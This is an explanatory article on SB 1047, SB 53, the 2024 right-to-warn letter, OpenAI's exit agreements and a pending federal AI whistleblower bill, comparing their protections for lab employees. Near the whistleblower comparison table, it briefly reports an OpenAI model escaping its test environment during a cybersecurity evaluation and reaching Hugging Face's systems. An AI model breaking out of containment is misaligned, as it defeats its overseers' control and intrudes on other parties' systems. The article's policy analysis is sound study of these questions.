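# Open Letters by AI Researchers and Lab Employees For and Against AI Safety Legislation

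## SB 1047 and the letters written about it

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers and write and follow a safety plan, and they could have been sued for carelessness. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the months before the veto, scientists, university researchers and employees of AI companies published open letters urging lawmakers to adopt or drop the bill.

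People read those letters partly for their signatories, because the best-known figures in the field disagreed. Of the three researchers the press often calls the "godfathers of AI", Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill, while Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed it. A state bill could matter this much because so much of the industry is in California. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. The bill would also have applied to companies based elsewhere if they did business in California.

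### What the bill would have required

Most of the duties fell on developers of "covered models". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both houses passed, defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A developer would reach both thresholds together if computing cost one dollar per 10^18 operations. At half that price, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million, so the dollar condition would have kept smaller developers out of the bill as hardware got cheaper. A developer could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, while the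 dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. In June 2024 a researcher at the RAND Corporation told TIME that no existing system would qualify as a covered model.

SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harm". The term covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties. It also covered a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, carried out by a model or with its precise instructions, that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The same thresholds applied when a model acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model made no material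 contribution.

Under the bill, a developer had to protect a model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a safety and security protocol before training it. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Before release, the developer had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company assessed the risk itself and did not need an agency's approval in advance. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the company's work each year. The company had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

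The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. The shutdown covered the training run, the model and any copies or modified versions, but only those the developer controlled. Developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them, therefore had no duty to shut down copies that others ran on their own computers.

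Liability depended on whether a company had taken "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how seriously the company had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap.

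The whistleblower provisions applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A developer could not, by contract or otherwise, stop employees from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of unreasonable risk were protected even if the model was too small for the bill to cover or the company had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers working on these risks. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. The protection was for reports to the two state offices, not to the press or the public, so on its own it would not have shielded a lab employee who disclosed a danger in an open letter.

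The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the regulations and laid the groundwork for CalCompute, a public cloud for researchers and startups, subject to later funding.

### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, having floated the idea in an outline bill the previous September. Three other senators joined him as coauthors. In California, outside organizations can also sponsor a bill, which means they promote it and often help draft it. Wiener's office named three sponsors in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action; and Encode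 Justice, a youth organization. Much of what the public heard about support for the bill came from these groups.

The main structure of SB 1047 was in place by its hearing on 2 April 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis prepared for that hearing, describes safeguards for powerful models, a state body to oversee them and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions after that, between 5 June and 22 August.

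The largest changes came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments Wiener had proposed. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, lists them. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so he had a stake in presenting the amendments well, but his list matches the final text. The amended bill no longer let the state seek civil penalties unless there was actual harm or an imminent threat. Wiener dropped a planned new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. He also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, only to record them before deployment. For people who adapt other companies' models, Wiener wrote the $10 million fine-tuning threshold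 into the bill so that no agency could lower it.

The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Developers could read the older wording as a promise about how a model would behave, whereas reasonable care concerns whether the developer did what a reasonable person would have done in its place. The Los Angeles Times, in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), described the amendments as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to the industry. That is fair for most of them, but others added requirements. Companies now had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which under the earlier draft they would only have sent to the state, and auditors faced binding rules and fines for misrepresentation.

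The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by a recorded vote of 48–16, and the Senate approved the changes on 29 August by 30–9. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) names the 48 Assembly members who voted for it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced slightly different numbers at the time, 49–15 for the Assembly and, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, 29–9 for the Senate. Perhaps members changed or added votes after his staff had counted.

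The legislature presented the bill to Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to decide. He vetoed it on 29 September. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that he objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models. Lawmakers had until 30 November to override the veto but did not.

In 2025 the legislature passed a successor, SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

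### What a sign-on letter is

An open letter is any letter that its author publishes. A sign-on letter is an open letter that a few people write and many others endorse by adding their names. Signers normally cannot edit the text, so a signature shows that the signer found the whole letter acceptable, but not which part persuaded them to sign. Signers' job titles and institutions usually appear beside their names, which gives the letter some of the employer's prestige even though the employer may hold the opposite view.

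An officer who signs a position letter commits the company, which can then bargain in a way that a hundred signers of a common text hardly could. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit behind one of the bill's sponsors, gives a partial list of the company's requests: much narrower enforcement before any harm, no Frontier Model Division, no mention of perjury, and no duty on cloud providers to vet their customers. Legislators largely made the first three changes in the final bill but kept the vetting requirement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", while adding that the company was not certain.

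An op-ed presents its author's own argument, subject to the publication's editors. Bengio published one supporting SB 1047 in *Fortune* around the time of the final votes. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all opposed the bill. A trade group's staff write its letters on behalf of member companies, and an outsider cannot tell which members wanted a letter or whether any of their engineers agreed.

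Lab employees had already signed a joint letter in 2024 asking their companies for a right to warn the public about risks, but that letter was not about SB 1047. The list below includes the main letters about the bill and some position letters for comparison.

| Date (2024) | Writers or signers | Addressee | Side | Names | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Scott Wiener | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, a startup incubator | For | 1 | Debate the bill on the facts |
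| Before 15 August | Anthropic | Chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee | Support if amended | The company | Narrow the enforcement powers and make other changes |
| 7 August | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell | Senate leader Mike McGuire, Assembly speaker Robert Rivas and Newsom | For | 4 | Support the bill |
| 9 September | Current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI | Newsom | For | At least 113 | Sign the bill |
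| Before the veto | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her | Newsom | For | 3 organizations | Sign the bill |
| Before the veto | Hollywood actors and directors | Public statement | For | More than 120 | Enact the bill |
| Before the veto | Researchers at the University of California and at Caltech | Open letters | Against | Two groups | Reject the bill |

The letter of 7 August does not fit the definition well. TIME describes the four professors as its coauthors, which makes it a joint letter, one that every signatory helped write.

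The numbers also depend on who counted and when. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, claimed support from more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models), over 70 academic researchers and more than 180 artists in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), issued on the day of the veto. Signatures can be added after a letter first appears, and advocates have an incentive to report the latest total.

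Signers responded to different versions of the bill depending on when they wrote. When Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell wrote, the bill still required reasonable assurance and created a Frontier Model Division. The lab employees published their letter on the day the legislature sent Newsom the final text, which did neither. An objection raised in July may no longer have applied by September.

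## The right-to-warn letter and the contracts that kept lab staff silent

Three months before lab employees wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, a smaller group of current and former staff asked their companies for the freedom to criticize them. Until that spring, people who left OpenAI risked losing a large part of their earnings if they criticized it. The press learned of this in May 2024, and the letter followed within three weeks.

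### OpenAI's exit agreements

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, left the company in May 2024. On 17 May Vox (2024) published an article by Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. The agreement combined a nondisclosure clause, which protects confidential information, with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. Piper wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

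OpenAI used departing employees' equity to pressure them to sign exit agreements. Startups pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, or become the employee's property, over time. At OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, equity often made up most of what employees expected to earn. Signing got them nothing new and only let them keep the equity they already owned. An employee who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of it, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

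OpenAI told Vox that it would not take equity from people who left without signing. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." About a day later Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted a fuller answer, which appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, but he conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation". He said he had not known about it and should have.

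Vox then obtained company documents that made this account harder to accept. One termination letter, excerpted on the blog mhlakhani (2024), required leavers to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. Two senior executives had signed that letter, and the chief operating officer had signed the non-disparagement agreement. The incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity also gave OpenAI nearly unlimited discretion to claw it back. Altman's signature was among those in the documents, and Gizmodo took this to suggest that he did know. His signature does not settle whether he knew how staff used the documents in exit talks. Whatever he knew, leavers could not be sure that OpenAI would never use the clause, so they had good reason to act as if it would.

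Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the agreement, expecting to lose his vested equity as a result. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2 million. VentureBeat reported that Kokotajlo explained on social media that he had joined hoping OpenAI would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable. It did not, and he lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI promised only after the press coverage that nobody would lose their vested equity.

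The company also withdrew part of the contracts. It told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard exit agreement to assure them about their equity and release them from their promise not to criticize the company. According to Bloomberg, the release covered agreements in which only the employee promised silence, so people whose agreements bound both sides could not rely on it. Outsiders had no way to check that every former employee received the message, because people still under the contract could not say so. The announcement did not lift the duty to keep confidential information secret, which became the main complaint of the letter that followed.

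### What the signers argued

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter is short, and each step of its argument depends on the one before.

The signers begin with the risks of AI, which they say range from entrenched inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". They cite AI companies, governments and other experts who had already acknowledged these risks, instead of trying to prove that the risks are real. This was a sensible choice in a letter addressed to AI companies, since a company could hardly dismiss a danger it had described in public.

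The signatories argue that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" will not change this. They name no company, but OpenAI was the obvious example. It was controlled by a nonprofit board, which fired Altman in November 2023. He was back within days, after investors including Microsoft pushed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

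The third step in the argument is that the companies know things outsiders do not about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work, and how likely different kinds of harm are. The signers say companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They do not believe every company would volunteer it.

Without effective government oversight of the companies, the signers conclude, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allow staff to raise concerns only with the companies that may be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower protection does not help, because it covers reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks that worry the signers were not yet regulated.

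This last point is why the right-to-warn letter and SB 1047 are part of the same dispute, even though the letter never mentions the bill. If a company in 2024 had released a model after skipping a safety test it had publicly promised to run, it might have broken no statute, and an employee who reported it might have had no protection. SB 1047's whistleblower provisions would have narrowed that gap.

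The signers, however, asked for commitments from the companies rather than a law from the legislature, although their letter argued that companies cannot be trusted to disclose things voluntarily. A promise to stop enforcing a contract is easier to check than a promise to be open, because the people bound by the contract will notice if the company breaks its promise.

### The four principles and the condition attached to them

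The first principle counters the terms of OpenAI's exit documents almost clause by clause. Under it, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. Because the principle covers only risk-related criticism, a company could still hold a former employee to a promise not to disparage its products for other reasons.

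Under the second principle, companies would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. An ordinary company hotline would not meet this standard, because staff would have to trust the company not to trace them and their reports would go only to the company.

Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients. Companies could still protect their trade secrets and other intellectual property.

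The fourth principle goes furthest, because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. It would commit companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". As their main concession, the signers accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first raise concerns through an adequate anonymous process once one exists that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organization. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go public.

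In effect, the letter offered that staff would use the channel before going to a newspaper if their company built one. A company that did not build one could not complain if staff went to a newspaper first. But the letter does not define "adequate" or "failed". If a board investigates a warning and disagrees with it, the employee may conclude that the process has failed, while the company may conclude that it worked and the employee was wrong. The letter has no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

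### Who signed

| Employer and status in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

The five named former OpenAI employees were Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic, was the only person to sign by name while employed at a frontier AI company. Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and nobody from Meta or xAI signed, so the letter is much better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry it addresses.

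Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. This is what one would expect if fear of the employer kept people quiet. The two anonymous former employees are harder to explain, since OpenAI had by then promised to release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. They may have doubted the promise or been concerned about new employers. The signers say only that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", given earlier cases in the industry.

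The letter lists each anonymous signer only as "currently OpenAI" or "formerly OpenAI", so a reader cannot tell whether that person worked on safety or had seen anything troubling. Endorsements from Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell partly made up for this by adding credibility, but the three could not testify to what went on inside OpenAI. Two months later, they joined Lawrence Lessig in writing in support of SB 1047. Kokotajlo and Saunders later wrote their own letter about the bill.

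### Replies and objections

OpenAI's reply committed it to little. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had just formed a Safety and Security Committee, but neither was what the signers had asked for. The hotline let staff reach the company, while the letter's second principle also called for a route to regulators and an independent body. The committee included Altman and many of the company's directors.

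Some readers found the accusations thin. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence but made only one specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage. He reported a belief among some staff that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before testing it adequately, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that agreements signed as a condition of employment may have prevented staff from saying more. This may well be right, but outsiders could not test it, because the agreements would also hide whether staff had strong evidence. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff could not speak freely, but weak evidence that any particular product was dangerous.

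Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower attorney who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, disputed the signers' account of whistleblower law. American employers can usually dismiss staff for almost any reason, but Kohn said that about 45 states, including California, recognize a "public policy" exception, which lets workers sue if their dismissal goes against an important public interest, Whistleblower Network News reported. He thought the exception should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if no law had been broken.

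Sayidali and colleagues are more pessimistic about the state rules, which they call patchy. They write that most states other than New York protect only reports of legal violations. They and Kohn may disagree partly because they have different kinds of law in mind, since statutes and court-made exceptions can differ within the same state. Even if Kohn is right, his argument covers warnings to the authorities and mainly helps employees a company has already fired. It would have done little for a departing OpenAI employee who had 60 days to sign, wanted to speak publicly, and stood to lose equity rather than a job.

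Companies can also fairly object that public disclosures could reveal details of a model's weaknesses that help competitors or attackers. An employee usually sees only part of the evidence and may mistake a risk that colleagues have already dealt with for one they are ignoring. The letter's provisos on trade secrets and internal channels partly address these concerns, but under the fourth principle the employee who wants to publish still decides whether it is necessary. Lawmakers have since answered the objection by protecting a narrower set of disclosures, made to officials and managers by employees with reasonable grounds for concern. A court can judge whether those grounds were reasonable without deciding whether the danger was real.

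### SB 53 and practice inside the companies

SB 53 revived a narrower version of the whistleblower protection that Newsom had vetoed with SB 1047. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovered a danger would probably not be covered. Legislators had removed contractors to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's description of the definition also does not mention former employees, who were eight of the thirteen signers of the 2024 letter.

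Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second ground addresses the signers' complaint that whistleblower law covers only illegal acts, but it applies only in extreme cases. A risk is catastrophic if it could foreseeably contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, certain serious acts by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

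The law protects trade secrets by limiting who reads whistleblower reports. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General must give strong consideration to trade secrets before sharing a report. Starting in 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the reports without names.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously, and to send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation. In 2024 OpenAI could have closed its hotline at will, but since the law took effect in January 2026, these developers have had to maintain such a channel. They do not have to provide the independent recipient or the route to the public that the signers wanted.

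A channel for raising concerns does not remove the fear of being fired. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger federal protection, stress how hard it is to prove retaliation in such a case, and the public facts do not establish it here. But her coworkers may still have concluded that she was fired for objecting, and changing exit contracts would not have prevented that.

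### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. The bill would forbid an employer to dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise penalize someone for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first term means a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The second covers breaches of federal law and any failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

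Federal law already protects government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers. Grassley's bill would extend that standard to people who work on AI in private companies. It would protect many more warnings than SB 53, which uses almost the same words but also requires a catastrophic risk. Grassley's bill also sets no threshold of computing power or revenue. But its wording defines the violation as the company's failure to respond to the danger, so an employee who reports a danger to the government before managers have had a chance to act might have a weaker claim.

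| | Right-to-warn letter | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | Federal bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Current and former employees | Employees, contractors, officers and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Dangers covered even if legal | Any risk-related concern | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
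| Outside recipients | Regulators, an independent body, the public | Two state offices | State Attorney General, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body. SB 53 lists escape from a developer's control among the dangerous kinds of conduct, but a break-in unlikely to injure dozens of people or cause $1 billion in damage would not qualify. She might also have been protected if OpenAI was breaching its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. Under the federal bill, she could have claimed protection for reporting a danger to public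 safety or national security, provided she reasonably believed that OpenAI was not dealing with it properly.

Under the federal bill, a worker who won their case would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The worker would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill would not provide rewards. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts this with the Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which can pay people who report securities fraud.

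No contract could waive the federal bill's protections, so a former OpenAI employee who had signed the lifelong non-disparagement agreement could still have gone to Congress. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could plausibly include canceling vested equity. But it would not outlaw non-disparagement agreements. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people inside the company with power to act. It would not protect a former employee who criticized the company in a newspaper or an open letter. SB 53 and SB 1047 have the same limit, so none of the three includes the right to warn the public that gave the 2024 letter its title.

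The bill has support but has not come to a vote. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Senator Chuck Grassley's office publicized a letter from 22 groups urging Cassidy to back the bill, and said it was needed because of AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792* (2026), still listed no action since the referral. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress regularly passes.

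In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent. A single senator can block this quick procedure by objecting, which is how several other bills failed in the Senate's last week before the election campaign, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). Grassley's attempt failed, and on 5 November Legal 500 described the bill as still pending. The defense bill was also unfinished at the start of December, when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported efforts to add chip export controls to it in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By then Democrats had won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. If the current Congress ends without passing Grassley's bill or the amendment, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

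## The professors' letters in favor of the bill

In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lessig urged California to pass SB 1047 and especially praised its whistleblower protections. In early September, all four signed a longer letter of support with 77 other academics, more than half of them PhD students or postdoctoral researchers.

### The letter of 7 August

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". To support this, they noted that the bill required no license, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable, that is, liable for a catastrophe even if they had taken every sensible precaution.

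The professors' list of omissions was accurate, but only because the bill had recently changed. The June version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The version amended on 3 July has a yearly audit instead (LegiScan). The committee's staff had also used the phrase "bare minimum" in June, but to describe what Californians should expect of the industry. That claim is easier to defend than the professors', because a list of omissions shows that lawmakers could have gone further but does not show that a weaker law would be ineffective.

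Some investors had dismissed the dangers as "science fiction scenarios". The professors conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing. They gave no number, but the probability need not be high to justify testing, since many people would want tests for a one-in-a-hundred chance of mass casualties. They also argued that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is a good reply to complaints about liability, because a company never pays for a disaster that never happens. It does not answer complaints about the bill's other costs, because a developer would have had to write the protocol, hire the auditor and certify its compliance every year even if the danger was imaginary.

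Opponents also predicted that startups would leave the state. The professors replied that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, which was not quite true of the July text. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have come under the bill whatever it spent. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that much computing costs $30 million. Wiener added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning a week after the professors wrote. Few startups spend even that much on a single model, so the professors were right that the bill gave most of them no new duties. But their reply does not address startups that build on a large company's open-weight models and worry that the company will stop publishing them.

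The professors added that moving out of California would not help a large developer, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business there. They also claimed that the bill was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China, but they did not name any provisions. A coalition of business and policy groups claimed nearly the opposite in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, writing that some of the bill's mandates "exceed even those of the EU AI Act". Both claims could be right, because the European law applies to many more companies and uses, while a narrower law can still impose stricter requirements on the few companies it covers.

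The professors thought the bill would burden large developers little, because these companies had already voluntarily promised much of what it required. Yet they did not trust the companies to keep these safety commitments, given "such massive incentives to do otherwise". The two claims are consistent if the law is aimed at the company that would break its promise first. This could also answer an opponent who objected that the law would be redundant if companies kept their promises and expensive if they did not. In September, the academics argued that a company that takes time to test loses ground to a rival that does not, and that a legal duty on both would remove the disadvantage. Senator Wiener's office later defended SB 53 in the same way, as a law that turns voluntary commitments into a "level playing field".

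### The September letter and its liability test

The academics wrote after both houses had passed the final bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) dates their letter to the week before 9 September. The academics were therefore describing a different version of the bill from the one the four professors had supported a month earlier.

| Provision | Text of 3 July | Final text |
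|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models covered | From 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | From 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Court orders against a developer | Only after harm or with an imminent threat | For any violation |
| Published price lists for models and computing | Required | Not required |

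Most of the changes favored developers, but the earlier audits and the wider power to seek court orders did not.

*Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024) opens by stating that its signers have "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", which is unusual in a sign-on letter, but all of them want Newsom to sign it. They also disagree about how fast AI will advance and which dangers matter most. One signer, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is well known for doubting that current methods will lead to human-level AI. The signers agree that there is a real risk of future systems enabling mass harm and some chance of increasingly dangerous systems within a few years. Stating both the agreement and the disagreements makes the letter more informative than one that implied full agreement, since readers know which forecast each signature supports.

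The published list has 81 names and a form for adding more. According to a note under the names, people signed in a personal capacity.

According to the academics, a developer could be financially responsible under SB 1047 only if four conditions all held:

1. The model caused or materially enabled one of the bill's critical harms, which the letter put at mass casualties or $500 million in damage.
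2. Training the model took more than $100 million and 10^26 operations.
3. A search engine, a weaker AI model or public information could not have led to the same harm.
4. The developer failed to take reasonable care.

On this account, if a terrorist group makes a pathogen with a developer's covered model, the developer is not liable if a textbook would have helped the group just as much, or if the developer tested the model properly and protected it with sensible safeguards.

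The California Legislature's final text was broader than the academics' four conditions. Some penalties did not require critical harm, since property damage of any amount from a violation could be enough. If a developer ignored its own safety protocol and its model then did $5 million of damage, the first condition would not be met, so by the academics' account the developer would owe nothing. Under the final text, it could owe a civil penalty. Such cases might have been rare, because the protocols concerned catastrophes, but the bill allowed penalties in them.

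Two of the other conditions are also too generous to developers. The second leaves out fine-tuned models. The third is fair for dangerous information that was easy to find elsewhere, which the bill excluded. But the bill had no similar exemption for something a model did by itself, even if a weaker model could have done it too. A court would have had to decide whether the covered model had "materially enabled" the harm. The first condition contains a smaller mistake in the other direction, because for weapons the bill counted only mass casualties, not $500 million in damage.

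The fourth condition, reasonable care, was a duty developers already had under tort law (the law of civil wrongs), as the academics noted. The bill would mostly have added a public enforcer and better records. A victim who sues for negligence has to find out what the company knew and tested. Under SB 1047, the company would already have recorded its tests and published a redacted protocol, and the Attorney General could have sued without waiting for a victim to do so.

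The academics also argued that victims should not bear the cost of a disaster. The bill would have done little to prevent this. It sent civil penalties to a state law enforcement fund and did not specify who would receive damages, because legislators had deleted the words "to persons aggrieved" in July. Victims could still have sued under existing law.

The academics' boldest claim is that if the prospect of liability persuades a company not to release a model, the company itself must believe that the risk of catastrophe is too high. If a release would earn $200 million and the company would have to pay $10 billion for a catastrophe, liability would stop the release only if the company thought it had more than a 2 percent chance of paying. But that chance depends on the courts as well as on the risk of catastrophe. A careful company might fear that a jury would judge it with hindsight, and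 it would have legal costs even if it won.

The argument is weakest for companies that give their models away. They may earn little from a release that benefits many other people, so even a small legal risk could stop them from releasing a model that is worthwhile for society. Liability can also deter too little. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay $10 billion in damages, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $9 billion.

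### Applications and open weights

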